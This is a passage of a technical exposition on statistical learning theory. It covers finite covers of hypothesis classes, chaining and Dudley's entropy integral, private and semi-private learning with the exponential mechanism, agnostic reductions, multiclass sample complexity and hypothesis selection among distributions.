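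A cover of a partial class consists of functions defined everywhere. Each member f of the class must have a representative in the cover that differs from f on at most a fraction ε of the inputs, counting only inputs where f is defined. This distance does not satisfy the triangle inequality, because a function that is undefined everywhere is at distance zero from both the constant 0 and the constant 1, which disagree on every input. The usual argument for obtaining covers from packings therefore does not apply.

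Alon and colleagues go through learning instead. A learner that sees enough labelled inputs returns a function close to f. One could get candidates for the cover by guessing the labels at random, but with m inputs the guess is right only with probability 3^(−m), which is too rarely. They show that about d ln(1/ε) well-chosen examples are enough to reconstruct the learner's output, so it is enough to guess those. Each f then has a reasonable chance of being approximated, and a version of the ε-net theorem for partial classes, due to Bourneuf, Charbit and Thomassé, turns the random guesses into a finite list of at most

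(1/ε)^(cd ln(1/ε))

functions, for some constant c.

For ordinary classes, whose functions are fully defined, the exponent is of order d. The extra factor of ln(1/ε) for partial classes cannot be removed in general, because for every d some partial classes of VC dimension d need covers of this size, with a smaller constant in place of c. Ignoring constants, the metric entropy at ε = 0.01 is about 4.6d for ordinary classes and 21d for the worst partial classes.

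This increase also appears in the bound for real-valued functions. Each round of the construction adds a term of order fat(γ) ln²(1/τ) to the metric entropy, and the number of rounds contributes the third logarithm. Mendelson and Vershynin needed only one logarithm at a constant multiple of γ, and it is an open problem whether one is enough at γ/2 + τ.

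## Using covers at many scales

For a class of VC dimension d, a single cover gives the right sample size only up to a logarithmic factor. It gives a bound of order √(d ln(n/d)/n) on the largest gap between empirical and true risk, while the true order is √(d/n). The extra logarithm arises because the union bound does not account for how close together the members of a fine cover are. Chaining removes it by combining covers of many radii.

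### Rademacher complexity and Massart's lemma

Chaining works with a measure of how well a class can fit random noise. Fix a sample of n inputs, toss a fair coin for each, and let σ_i be 1 or −1 according to the ith coin. The Rademacher complexity of the class on this sample is

Rad = E[ sup over f of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i) ],

where the expectation is over the coins. It is zero for a class with one function. If the class produces all 2ⁿ labellings of the sample, some member outputs 1 exactly where σ_i = 1, so Rad = 1/2.

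The ghost-sample argument bounds the expected largest value of R(h) − R̂(h) by twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the losses, one for each of its two samples. Under zero-one loss, the losses have the same complexity as the hypotheses, because the loss is either h(x) or 1 − h(x) and flipping a random sign does not change its distribution. Replacing one example changes this largest gap by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions with this property, then shows that it exceeds its expectation by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ.

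For a finite set of N functions whose root-mean-square size on the sample is at most s, Massart's lemma gives

Rad ≤ s √(2 ln N/n).

To prove the lemma, take any λ > 0. The exponential of λ times the largest signed sum is at most the total of the corresponding exponentials for all N functions. Each of these has expectation at most exp(λ²ns²/2), because (eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ)/2 ≤ exp(u²/2). Taking logarithms bounds the expected largest sum by (ln N)/λ + λns²/2, and minimizing over λ gives the lemma.

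The factor s makes chaining possible. The finite-class guarantee assumed only that losses lie between 0 and 1, but Massart's lemma gives a much smaller bound when all the functions are small.

### What a single cover loses

For classifiers, one hypothesis for each labelling of the sample forms a cover of radius zero on that sample. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma it has at most (en/d)^d members, so Massart's lemma with s = 1 gives

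Rad ≤ √(2d ln(en/d)/n).

This is 3.3 times √(d/n) when n = 100d, 4.5 times when n = 10,000d, and 5.4 times when n = 1,000,000d.

A coarser cover does not stop the growth. If every function lies within ε of a representative in the root-mean-square distance on the sample, then

Rad ≤ ε + √(2 ln N(ε)/n).

The radius must be of order √(d/n) for the first term to be of that order. In classes for which Haussler's lemma is nearly tight, the metric entropy at this radius is of order d ln(n/d), so the bound again contains a logarithmic factor.

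The true complexity does not grow this way. Suppose the sample consists of d shattered inputs, each repeated n/d times. The best hypothesis labels an input 1 exactly when its n/d random signs have a positive sum, so each input contributes about 0.4√(n/d) on average. Summing over the d inputs and dividing by n gives a complexity of about 0.4√(d/n).

### Chaining

Kolmogorov invented chaining, and Richard Dudley first applied it to averages over random samples, according to *Shallow Packings in Geometry* (2014). The method takes covers C₁, C₂, … of decreasing radii and, for each function f, picks a representative f_j in each cover. Then

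f = f₁ + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (f_k − f_{k−1}) + (f − f_k).

The Rademacher complexity of the whole class is at most the sum of the complexities of the terms on the right. Each term except the last ranges over a finite set, so Massart's lemma applies to it. If the covers have radii ε_j, the triangle inequality bounds the size of f_j − f_{j−1} by ε_j + ε_{j−1}, and there are at most N(ε_j)N(ε_{j−1}) such differences. The last term contributes at most ε_k.

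For a class of VC dimension d, Haussler's lemma at disagreement radius ε² gives a root-mean-square cover of radius ε with at most (2e/ε)^(2d) members. Covers of radius 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on each contribute a term to the multi-scale bound.

| Term | Largest size | Bound on its complexity, in units of √(d/n) |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 4.00 |
| f₂ − f₁ | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| f₃ − f₂ | 0.011 | 0.08 |
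| All later terms together | 0.0011 | 0.01 |

The total is 4.8√(d/n) for every n, since f − f_k vanishes as k grows. At each level, the logarithm of the cover's size increases by the same amount while the differences shrink tenfold, so the very fine covers that earlier produced ln(n/d) now contribute almost nothing.

ERM over the class therefore has an excess risk of at most

9.6√(d/n) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

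with probability at least 1 − δ, which proves the sample size of order (d + ln(1/δ))/α². The improvement is in the order only. With these constants, chaining gives a smaller bound than counting labellings once n exceeds about 37,000d.

### Dudley's entropy integral

If each radius is half the one before, starting from ε₀ = 1 with the zero function as the only representative, the sum becomes an integral. The differences at level j have size at most 3ε_j, and there are at most N(ε_j)² of them, so Massart's lemma gives 6ε_j√(ln N(ε_j)/n). This is 12 times the distance from ε_{j+1} to ε_j, multiplied by √(ln N(ε_j)/n). Covering numbers grow as the radius shrinks, so the product is at most 12 times the integral of √(ln N(ε)/n) between those radii. Stopping at the last radius above 2a leaves an error of at most 4a. For functions with values in [−1,1] and any cutoff a between 0 and 1,

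Rad ≤ 4a + (12/√n) ∫ₐ¹ √(ln N(ε)) dε.

Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, give the constant as 10 instead of 12. Their proof sets 2ε_j² + 2ε_{j−1}² equal to 6ε_j², but the sum is 10ε_j² because ε_{j−1} = 2ε_j. The triangle inequality gives 9ε_j² and the constant 12. The error does not affect any rate. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof of a bound of this type that follows the same steps, from halved radii to the integral.

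When the metric entropy is of order ε^(−q), the integrand is ε^(−q/2). For q < 2, its integral down to zero is finite, so the cutoff a can be zero. At q = 2, the integral is ln(1/a), which adds a factor of ln n. For q > 2, the integral grows like a^(1−q/2) as a shrinks, and the best cutoff is of order n^(−1/q).

| Metric entropy ε^(−q) | One cover | Chaining | Factor in n that halves the error: one cover | Factor in n that halves the error: chaining |
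|---|---|---|---|---|
| q < 2 | n^(−1/(2+q)) | n^(−1/2) | 2^(2+q) | 4 |
| q = 2 | n^(−1/4) | (ln n)/√n | 16 | slightly more than 4 |
| q > 2 | n^(−1/(2+q)) | n^(−1/q) | 2^(2+q) | 2^q |

For the 1-Lipschitz functions on [0,1] with f(0) = 0, the log covering number grows in proportion to 1/ε (q = 1). The zigzag functions with 2^j pieces form a cover of radius 2^(−j) with 2^(2^j) members, so chaining bounds the Rademacher complexity by 12.1/√n. The best single zigzag cover gives a bound of about 2.1n^(−1/3). The chaining bound is smaller above about 35,000 examples, and at a million examples it is 0.012, compared with 0.021 for the single cover.

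For q > 2, the rate n^(−1/q) can be exact. Take uniform inputs on a cube with q input variables, and let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest sampled input. This function is 1-Lipschitz and equals zero on the whole sample, but its true mean is of order n^(−1/q). Therefore, no bound on the gap that holds for all 1-Lipschitz functions at once can be of smaller order.

Approximations inside the integral can raise the exponent of n. *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) applies the bound to a Lipschitz class whose metric entropy is of order ε^(−D) ln(1/ε). It replaces the logarithm with 1/ε to simplify the integral, which makes the best cutoff of order n^(−1/(D+1)). Keeping the logarithm would give n^(−1/D), up to logarithmic factors.

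For real-valued classes, the fat-shattering dimension can be used to bound the covering numbers. *Entropy, dimension and the Elton-Pajor Theorem* bounds the metric entropy on any sample by a constant times fat(ε/8) ln²(2/ε). The complexity is then of order 1/√n if the integral of √fat(ε/8) · ln(2/ε) from 0 to 1 is finite, which is true when fat(γ) grows like γ^(−q) with q < 2.

### Hypotheses with small losses

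The upper limit of the integral can be the largest root-mean-square size of any function in the class, rather than 1, so hypotheses with small losses form a class with small complexity. Srebro and colleagues use this for smooth losses, whose slope changes at a rate of at most B. A nonnegative smooth loss with value ℓ has a slope of at most √(4Bℓ), so it is nearly flat where it is nearly zero. So for hypotheses with empirical loss at most r, a sup cover of the predictions with radius ε gives a cover of the losses with radius √(12Br)·ε.

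Rad for the losses of these hypotheses is then at most of order √(Br) · ln^1.5 n times the largest Rad of the predictions on any n inputs. If that largest Rad is of order 1/√n and the best hypothesis has risk zero, the excess risk of ERM is of order 1/n up to a factor of ln³ n. Srebro and colleagues show only that the constant in front is at most 10⁵, so the theorem gives a rate but no useful sample size.

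### The error at the cutoff

Some classes have small covers only above a certain radius. The cutoff a lets chaining use only these covers, but the bound must then include a term proportional to a. An example is the class of all vectors of length n whose entries are a or −a. The zero vector is within a of every one of them, so N(a) = 1 and the integral from a upwards is zero. But for any outcome of the coins, the class contains the vector with entries aσ_i, so Rad = a. Alon and colleagues use this example in their October 2026 paper to show that the coefficient of a must be at least 1, compared with 4 in Dudley's bound.

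The coefficient of a in Dudley's bound matters when only the fat-shattering dimension at one scale γ is known. If a class with values in [−1,1] has finite fat(γ), it has covers of every radius above γ/2 whose sizes do not depend on n, but finer covers of this kind are not guaranteed in general. Passing from Rademacher complexity to the largest gap adds a factor of 2, so the best possible guarantee is a gap of γ + τ, where τ is an extra error that shrinks as n grows. Setting a = γ/2 in Dudley's bound gives 4γ instead of γ, and more examples do not reduce it.

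A single cover has the right coefficient, because its error term is just its radius. Aiyer and colleagues took this route in May 2026. They use one sup cover of radius γ/2 + τ/8 on the sample and apply Massart's lemma to it. The sample size is of order

(A/τ²) ln²(A/τ²), where A = F ln(1/τ) + ln(1/δ),

and F is now the fat-shattering dimension at a scale slightly above γ. The logarithms come from the size of the cover, as in the binary case.

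Aiyer and colleagues also prove that three conditions are equivalent for a bounded class: its largest gap can be brought below γ + τ for every τ > 0, it is learnable in absolute error to within γ/2 + τ of its best member for every τ > 0, and its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale above γ. Earlier work on uniform convergence had left a factor of two between the scales.

That factor matters in a result about comparing generative models. One way to measure the distance between a model's output distribution and the true one is the largest difference in mean over a class of test functions. Aiyer and colleagues show that if the test functions are bounded, either samples from the true distribution suffice to estimate this distance, or, for any c below 3, no algorithm can always pick a model whose distance is at most c times the better model's. A factor of 3 is always achievable. Their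 proof would fail if the uniform convergence bound were twice as large.

### Aligned covers

Alon and colleagues obtained the right coefficient without the logarithms. This is difficult because, when the radii decrease towards a instead of zero, the triangle inequality bounds the differences between successive representatives only by ε_j + ε_{j−1}. These bounds approach 2a, so their sum no longer converges.

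The solution is to move the representatives. Suppose f lies within R of its current representative y and within r < R of a member x of the next cover. The new representative has to be within r only of functions that satisfy both conditions, so it can be moved from x towards y. Alon and colleagues prove that some z within √(R² − r²) of y lies within r of every such function. If x is already that close to y, take z = x. Otherwise, let z be the point on the segment from y to x at distance √(R² − r²) from y, and draw the plane through z perpendicular to the segment. A function on y's side of the plane is at least as close to z as to x, so it is within r of z. For a function f on the other side, the angle at z between y and f is at least a right angle, so the squared distance from f to z is at most R² − (R² − r²) = r². According to the paper, ChatGPT supplied this lemma.

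When a = 0.1 and the radii are 0.1039 and 0.1010, the triangle inequality bounds the difference between representatives by 0.205, but aligned representatives differ by at most 0.025. For radii a + 4^(−j), the differences between aligned representatives shrink in proportion to 2^(−j).

Alignment makes the covers larger, because the position of z depends on the whole sequence of earlier choices. The number of representatives at level j is at most the product of the sizes of the first j covers, so its logarithm is at most the sum of their metric entropies. Since the differences halve at each level, this changes only the constant in front of the integral:

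Rad ≤ a + (32/√n) ∫₀¹ √(ln N(a + t²)) dt.

For a = γ/2, their covering bound makes ln N(a + t²) at most a constant times F ln³(e/t). The integral of ln^1.5(e/t) is finite, so

Rad ≤ γ/2 + C√(F/n)

for some constant C. A gap of at most γ + τ then requires on the order of (F + ln(1/δ))/τ² examples, the same as for binary classes with F in place of d. The extra logarithms in the covering bound do no harm here, since the integral converges for any fixed power of the logarithm.

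A matching lower bound shows that neither part of the error can be reduced in general. Alon and colleagues prove this using sums of two functions with separate inputs. The first function comes from a binary class and is scaled by 1 − γ/2, and the second is any function with values strictly between −γ/2 and γ/2. The second function can be near −γ/2 on every sampled input and near γ/2 everywhere else, which produces a gap of γ at every sample size. The binary part adds its own error, and reducing that error to τ takes on the order of (F + ln(1/δ))/τ² examples.

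### Where choosing from one cover works better

Chaining bounds the largest gap over the whole class, so it cannot help when that gap is large, even if a good learning algorithm exists. Kulkarni's class, which consists of the finite sets and the whole interval, has a two-member cover under uniform inputs, and ERM over that cover succeeds. But the class produces every labelling of a sample of distinct inputs, so Rad = 1/2 and the bound on the gap is 1. Dudley's integral measures distances on the sample, where many sets in the class are far from both members of the cover.

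The same thing happens at a fixed scale. Suppose the class contains all functions with values strictly between 0 and 0.2, and every label is 0.01. ERM may return a function that equals 0.01 on the sample and 0.199 elsewhere, which has an excess absolute error of 0.189. The constant function 0.1 covers the class and has an excess error of 0.09. This factor of about two is the difference between uniform convergence at scale γ and learning at scale γ/2.

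In very large classes, the finest scales make the chaining bound for ERM worse than the optimal rate. With squared loss and a well-specified class of metric entropy ε^(−q), differences of size about ε among hypotheses within ε of the true function contribute a fluctuation of order ε^(1−q/2)/√n. Setting this equal to the excess risk ε² gives the optimal rate n^(−2/(2+q)). Chaining also adds the contributions of all smaller differences. These increase the total by only a constant factor when q < 2, but they dominate when q > 2, and the bound for ERM rises to n^(−1/q).

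*Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions* attributes the possible gap between ERM's rate and the optimal rate to the difference between Dudley's integral, which adds up all scales, and Sudakov's lower bound, which uses only one. A single cover of the right radius leaves out finer differences between hypotheses, so a learner that chooses from the cover cannot fit them.

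The advantage depends on the class being well-specified. *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk* shows that without this assumption, when q > 2, ERM over the class attains the rate n^(−1/q), while an estimator that combines the members of one cover attains only n^(−1/(q+1)).

*Optimal learning via local entropies and sample compression* (2017) studies ERM over a cover, which it calls "skeleton estimates". Its bounds recover the optimal rate in some cases. However, it describes the algorithm as mainly of theoretical interest, because searching the cover is unlikely to be as efficient as ERM over the class.

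## Learning algorithms that search a finite cover

ERM over the whole class is usually faster, but a finite list of hypotheses makes possible some tasks that are hard or impossible with an infinite class. Private learning is a well-studied example.

### Differential privacy and the exponential mechanism

Suppose each example records a patient's blood pressure and whether the patient later had a heart attack. An ERM algorithm for thresholds might return a threshold equal to one of the sampled blood pressures, and publishing it would reveal a patient's reading.

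A randomised algorithm is λ-differentially private if replacing any one example, in any sample, multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^λ. Papers on privacy usually write ε for λ, but here ε is the radius of a cover. With λ = 0.1, one patient's record can raise the probability of an outcome by at most 10.5%. This condition is called pure privacy, and approximate privacy also lets the probability rise by a tiny added amount ν. Both conditions must hold for every sample, however unusual, because an attacker may already know a lot about the data. Deterministic ERM violates both, since replacing one example can change its output, which raises the probability of the new output from 0 to 1.

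The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar developed for auctions, replaces the minimum with a random choice that favours good hypotheses. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, turned it into a learning algorithm for finite classes. If h makes k(h) mistakes on the sample, the algorithm returns h with probability proportional to

exp(−λk(h)/2).

Replacing one example changes every k(h) by at most 1. Each weight therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(λ/2), and so does the sum of the weights. The probability of h is its weight divided by the sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^λ.

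The random choice reduces accuracy only slightly. Any hypothesis that makes at least (2/λ) ln(N/δ) more mistakes than the best one has at most δ/N times the best one's weight. There are fewer than N such hypotheses, so the algorithm returns one of them with probability at most δ. For 100 hypotheses, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the returned hypothesis makes at most 152 more mistakes than the best one. This bound is the same at any sample size, and it is 1.5% of a sample of 10,000.

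Kasiviswanathan and colleagues conclude that a number of examples of order

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) · max(1/α², 1/(λα))

is enough. When λ is at least α, privacy affects only the constant. For thresholds under uniform inputs, with 100 representatives, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ERM needed 1,839 examples. The exponential mechanism needs about 2,330 at λ = 1 and about 4,860 at λ = 0.1.

The mechanism needs a finite list that does not depend on the private sample. If the learner knows the input distribution, a cover provides one. Alon and colleagues (2019) note that every class of finite VC dimension can then be learned privately from roughly as many examples as without privacy.

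### Thresholds without a known distribution

No finite set of thresholds is a cover under every input distribution, which is an obstacle for private learning. Take points a₁ < b₁ < a₂ < b₂ < … in [0,1]. Under the distribution D_k, the input is a_k or b_k with probability 1/2 each, and the labels are 1 for a_k and 0 for b_k. A threshold has risk below 1/2 under D_k only if it separates a_k from b_k, so each threshold has risk below 1/2 under at most one of these distributions.

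Suppose that a purely private learner returns thresholds and, for each of K such distributions, succeeds with probability at least 1/2. For every k, there is then a sample of n examples on which it returns a good threshold for D_k at least half the time. We can turn any fixed sample into that one by replacing its n examples one at a time. On the fixed sample, the learner must therefore return a good threshold for D_k with probability at least e^(−λn)/2. These K probabilities belong to separate outcomes and add up to at most 1, so

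n ≥ ln(K/2)/λ.

At λ = 0.1, a million pairs of points require at least 132 examples. With infinitely many pairs, no sample size is enough.

This argument covers only pure privacy and learners that return thresholds. Bun, Nissim, Stemmer and Vadhan extended the impossibility to approximate privacy in 2015, and Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran extended it in 2018 to learners that may return any rule. The 2018 theorem applies to every class of infinite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on every deterministic learner that predicts labels one at a time, while some hypothesis in the class still fits all the labels. It is infinite for thresholds on [0,1], because the adversary can always ask about a point between the largest input labelled 1 and the smallest input labelled 0, and then declare the prediction wrong. At any sample size n,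 no private learner with λ = 0.1 and ν of order 1/(n² ln n) achieves a risk of 1/16 with failure probability 1/16 on a class of infinite Littlestone dimension.

### Public inputs and private labels

Some people agree to share their data, and unlabelled data are often easy to collect. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer therefore proposed semi-private learning in 2013, in which the learner receives a private labelled sample and a public sample and must protect only the private one.

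Alon and colleagues analyse a two-step algorithm for this setting. It first builds a cover from public unlabelled inputs by keeping one hypothesis for each labelling. The exponential mechanism then uses the private examples to choose a member of the cover. Since the private examples play no part in building the cover, the privacy proof for finite classes applies unchanged. The approximation lemma bounds what the cover adds to the risk. For a class of VC dimension d, an excess risk of α takes on the order of

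(d ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ))/α public inputs

and

(d ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ)) · max(1/α², 1/(λα)) private examples.

For thresholds at α = 0.1, the earlier cover of 159 members built from 158 inputs is fine enough. At λ = 1, about 8,250 private examples are enough to choose a hypothesis from it with a failure probability of 5%.

If the public examples had labels, on the order of d/α² of them would be enough to learn without any private data. The two-step algorithm needs only about d/α unlabeled public inputs, and Alon and colleagues prove that this dependence on α is nearly optimal.

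Suppose a semi-private learner for thresholds reaches excess risk α with m public examples. We use it to build a learner that needs no public data. In a mixture, let each example be genuine with probability p = 1/(100m) and otherwise come from a dummy source with coin-toss labels. With probability at least 99%, a public sample of m examples from this mixture contains no genuine example, so the new learner can generate the public sample itself from the dummy source. For the private sample, it mixes its genuine examples with dummy ones and uses each genuine example at most once, which preserves privacy. As before, an excess risk of α on the mixture means an excess risk of α/p = 100mα on the original problem. The impossibility theorem rules out an excess risk below 1/16, so m must be at least 1/(1600α).

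The bound therefore grows like 1/α, but its constant is so small that it requires only seven public examples at α = 0.0001. It holds even if the public examples have labels and the learner satisfies only approximate privacy. For pure privacy, Alon and colleagues show that for every class, either a purely private learner needs no public data, or every purely semi-private learner needs on the order of 1/α public examples.

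### Agnostic learning from realisable learning

A factor of ln(1/α) remains between the upper and lower bounds on public examples. Hopkins and colleagues remove it with a construction that they designed for a more general purpose, which is to turn any learner for the realisable case into an agnostic one. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw an unlabelled sample of m inputs and a separate labelled sample.
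2. Run the realisable learner on the unlabelled sample once for each labelling that H produces on it, and collect the outputs in a list.
3. Return the member of the list with the fewest mistakes on the labelled sample.

Let h* be the best hypothesis in H. One run in the second step uses exactly the labels of h*, even if the true labels are very different. In that run the learner is in the realisable case with target h*, so if m is large enough for accuracy α/2 and failure probability δ/2, its output is within α/2 of h* with probability at least 1 − δ/2. By the approximation lemma, the risk of this output is at most α/2 above that of h*. ERM over the finite list then finds a hypothesis that is nearly as good, without having to identify which run produced this output.

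The list has at most 2^m members, so on the order of (m + ln(1/δ))/α² labelled examples are enough. If H has VC dimension d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a smaller bound on the length of the list, and (d ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ))/α² labelled examples are enough, up to a constant factor.

The method does not depend on uniform convergence. Kulkarni's class, which consists of the finite subsets of an interval and the interval itself, does not have uniform convergence under uniform inputs, but a realisable learner needs only one example. The reduction runs that learner on a single input with each possible label, and the two outputs, the constants 0 and 1, form a cover of radius zero. The reduction also works when the learner is given only a family that contains the input distribution.

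In general, the list need not be an epsilon-cover. Hopkins and colleagues call it a non-uniform cover, meaning a random set C of hypotheses such that, for each fixed h in H, C contains a member within ε of h with probability at least 1 − δ. A uniform cover must, with the same probability, contain a close member for every h at once. The weaker condition is enough for learning because the distribution of the examples determines h* before the algorithm draws its sample, so an adversary who chooses the distribution cannot know in advance which hypotheses the random list will miss.

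The difference affects how many inputs the learner needs. Suppose that h_i labels only the number i with 1, that h₀ labels everything 0, and that the inputs are uniform on an unknown set of 1,000 whole numbers from a very large range. The h_i with i in the set are at distance 0.001 from h₀ and 0.002 from each other, so an internal cover of radius 0.0005 must contain all 1,000. To build it, the learner has to see every number in the set, which takes about 9,900 inputs for a probability of 95%. Seeing one fixed number in the set with the same probability takes 2,995 inputs.

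Hopkins and colleagues use such an example to prove that uniform covers need an extra factor of ln(1/ε) for some families of distributions. Their proof applies only to covers inside the class, and they conjecture that the restriction is unnecessary. They also show that classes of finite VC dimension never need a larger factor. If a cover of radius ε/2 has N members and the reduction is run with failure probability δ/N instead of δ, then by the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, the list contains a hypothesis within ε/2 of each member. The list is therefore a uniform cover of radius ε. The smaller failure probability adds a term of order (ln N)/ε, which produces the factor ln(1/ε).

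Semi-private learning needs only the non-uniform cover. If the realisable learner is one that needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/α examples, and the exponential mechanism replaces ERM in the third step, then on the order of

(d + ln(1/δ))/α

public inputs are enough. For fixed d and δ this matches the lower bound. The number of private examples still contains the factor ln(1/α), and removing it would require a better analysis or a replacement for the exponential mechanism.

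The third step also works with other finite-class learners, for example when an adversary may replace a fraction of the examples with anything. In that case, Hopkins and colleagues run the realisable learner on every labelling of every subset of the unlabelled sample, because one of the subsets contains only clean inputs. The method tolerates any fraction below α/(1 + α), or about 9% at α = 0.1, which is the best possible.

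With infinitely many labels, the reduction can fail because the list may be infinite, and for some classes no reduction exists. For example, if the outputs are real numbers and each hypothesis encodes its own identity in the digits of every output, one clean example identifies the target, but a little label noise destroys the code. Such a class is learnable in the realisable case but not in the agnostic one. Hopkins and colleagues therefore first round the outputs to finitely many values and require that the rounded class be learnable.

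### Many labels

When there are many categories, such as words or products, *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2025) combines a finite cover outside the class with a much shorter list drawn from it.

The Natarajan dimension and the DS dimension both generalise the VC dimension. A class Natarajan-shatters a set of inputs if there are two labellings of the set that differ on every input, and the class can produce every labelling that takes each input's label from one of the two. The Natarajan dimension, Nat, is the size of the largest such set. The DS dimension, named after Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, is the size of the largest set that meets a weaker condition. The class must be able to produce a finite, non-empty collection of labellings of the set in which, for every labelling and every input, another labelling in the collection differs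 at that input and nowhere else. With two labels, both dimensions equal the VC dimension. With infinitely many labels, a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite, and some classes with Nat = 1 are not learnable.

Earlier work had given an agnostic sample size of about DS^1.5/α². Up to logarithmic factors, and leaving out the dependence on δ, Cohen and colleagues improve it to

Nat/α² + DS^1.5/α.

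If Nat = 1, DS = 100 and α = 0.001, each term is a million, while the earlier bound is a billion. The known lower bounds are of order Nat/α² and DS/α, so only the second term is larger than its lower bound, by a factor of √DS.

The first of the algorithm's three stages builds the finite cover. Ideally, the algorithm would run a realisable learner on the examples that h* labels correctly, but these are unknown. Trying all subsets of the n examples would produce up to 2ⁿ functions. Cohen and colleagues instead use a compression scheme, a learner whose output depends on only k of the examples, where k is at most of order DS^1.5, up to logarithmic factors. Trying every choice of k examples gives about n^k functions. For n = 10,000 and k = 50, that is 10²⁰⁰ functions, compared with about 10³⁰¹⁰ for all subsets.

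These functions may lie outside the class, and the cover is again non-uniform. Its notion of closeness is also one-sided. With high probability, some f in the finite set F satisfies

P( h*(x) = y and f(x) ≠ h*(x) ) ≤ ε.

Inputs where h* is wrong do not count. The approximation lemma still holds for this f, because f can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h* is right and f differs from it.

ERM over F would need on the order of ln|F|/α² examples, which brings back the larger dimension in the leading term. The second stage therefore selects a short list of functions from F, so that each input has only a few candidate labels. On nearly all the examples where h* is right, the list must contain the label that h* predicts. Containing the true label often is not enough. For example, suppose the class consists of the constant predictions, and the label is 0 with probability 1/3 and otherwise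 uniform on 1, …, 100. The list of the constants 1 to 100 contains the true label two thirds of the time, but a classifier restricted to that list can be right on only 0.67% of examples, while the best hypothesis, the constant 0, is right on a third.

Cohen and colleagues achieve this with multiplicative weights, a method from online learning. All functions in F start with equal weight. In each of T rounds, the algorithm draws a function at random according to the weights, adds it to the list, and looks at one new example. If no earlier function on the list labels this example correctly, the algorithm raises the weight of every function that does.

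Call such an event a reward for the function. On a random example, only the first correct function on the list can earn a reward, so the list's expected total reward is at most 1. The standard guarantee for multiplicative weights then implies that every fixed f in F has an expected total reward of at most 2 + 4 ln|F|. Since the expected reward of f cannot rise as the list grows, its expected reward in the last round is at most

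(2 + 4 ln|F|)/T.

If F has a million members, the average probability that f is right while the list misses the label falls to 0.1 after 573 rounds. The number of rounds is proportional to 1/α instead of 1/α².

In the third stage, the algorithm learns a classifier that chooses only among the labels on the list. The list has at most T labels at each input, so known bounds for finitely many labels give a sample size of order Nat · ln T/α² plus a term for δ. At some inputs h* may predict a label that is not on the list, so Cohen and colleagues treat h* as undefined there and use the theory of partial classes. Each of the three stages adds at most ε to the risk.

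Restricting the labels can also help. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a fixed function, which need not belong to the class, determines every label. The bounds depend on the diameter K, the largest number of inputs on which two hypotheses disagree. The algorithm memorises the labels of the sampled inputs and uses an ERM hypothesis everywhere else. For a class of two hypotheses, 8(K^(1/3) ln(4/δ)^(2/3) + 2 ln(4/δ))/α examples are enough. Applying this result to every pair and taking a union bound extends it to finite classes, and keeping one hypothesis for each labelling of a separate sample extends it to classes of finite VC dimension d. Up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ, the sample size is then (K^(1/3)d^(2/3) + d)/α, compared with an earlier bound of order K/α. For any d and any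 sufficiently large K ≥ d, the new bound is tight for some classes.

### Choosing among candidate distributions

Comparing hypotheses in pairs is an old idea from density estimation, where the learner must find a probability distribution close to the unknown P that generated its sample. The usual measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a class of distributions has a finite cover in this distance, the learner can choose a distribution from the cover.

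Choosing a distribution from a cover is harder than choosing a classifier. The fraction of mistakes on the sample estimates a classifier's risk. But the distance from P to a candidate distribution is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it cannot be estimated by replacing P with the empirical distribution. If the candidate is continuous, it gives the set of sampled points probability 0, while the empirical distribution gives that set probability 1, so the estimated distance is always 1.

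The learner can instead compare candidates only on the events that distinguish them. For each pair of candidates, let A be the set of outcomes to which the first gives a higher probability or density than the second. The probabilities that the two candidates assign to A differ by exactly their total variation distance. One classical rule returns the candidate Ĥ that minimizes the largest gap, over all these sets, between its probability for the set and the fraction of samples that fall in it.

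Let H* be the candidate closest to P, at distance τ, and suppose that every sample frequency is within t of the true probability. The worst error of H* on these sets is then at most τ + t, and the rule ensures that the worst error of Ĥ is no larger. On the set that separates Ĥ from H*, the two candidates therefore differ by at most 2τ + 2t, which bounds the distance between them. By the triangle inequality, the distance from P to Ĥ is at most

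3τ + 2t.

There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so ln(N²/δ)/(2t²) samples are enough. For 1,000 candidates, t = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is 3,363.

If P belongs to the class, a cover of radius ε gives τ ≤ ε and a final distance of at most 3ε + 2t. For classifiers, the coefficient of ε was 1. An example with four outcomes and two candidates shows how the loss arises. Let P give them probabilities 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, and let the candidates be

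- H* = (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20)
- H′ = (0.29, 0.11, 0.21, 0.39).

H* is at distance 0.10 from P and H′ at distance 0.28. H* gives higher probabilities than H′ to only the first two outcomes. Together, these outcomes have probability 0.60 under H*, 0.40 under H′ and 0.50 under P, so the comparison is a tie. The learner could estimate each of the four probabilities directly, but not when there are vastly more outcomes than samples. Bun, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Private Hypothesis Selection*, recall that no method that returns one of the candidates can improve on the factor of 3 in general. Returning a mixture of candidates lowers the factor to 2.

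Bun and colleagues make the selection private. All comparisons use the same sample, so replacing one point could reverse many of them at once. The algorithm gives each candidate a score, the smallest number of sample points that someone would have to change for it to lose a comparison. Replacing one point changes every score by at most 1, so the exponential mechanism can choose among the scores. For a final distance slightly above 3τ, the sample size is of order

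ln N/τ² + ln N/(λτ).

The first term is also the cost without privacy.

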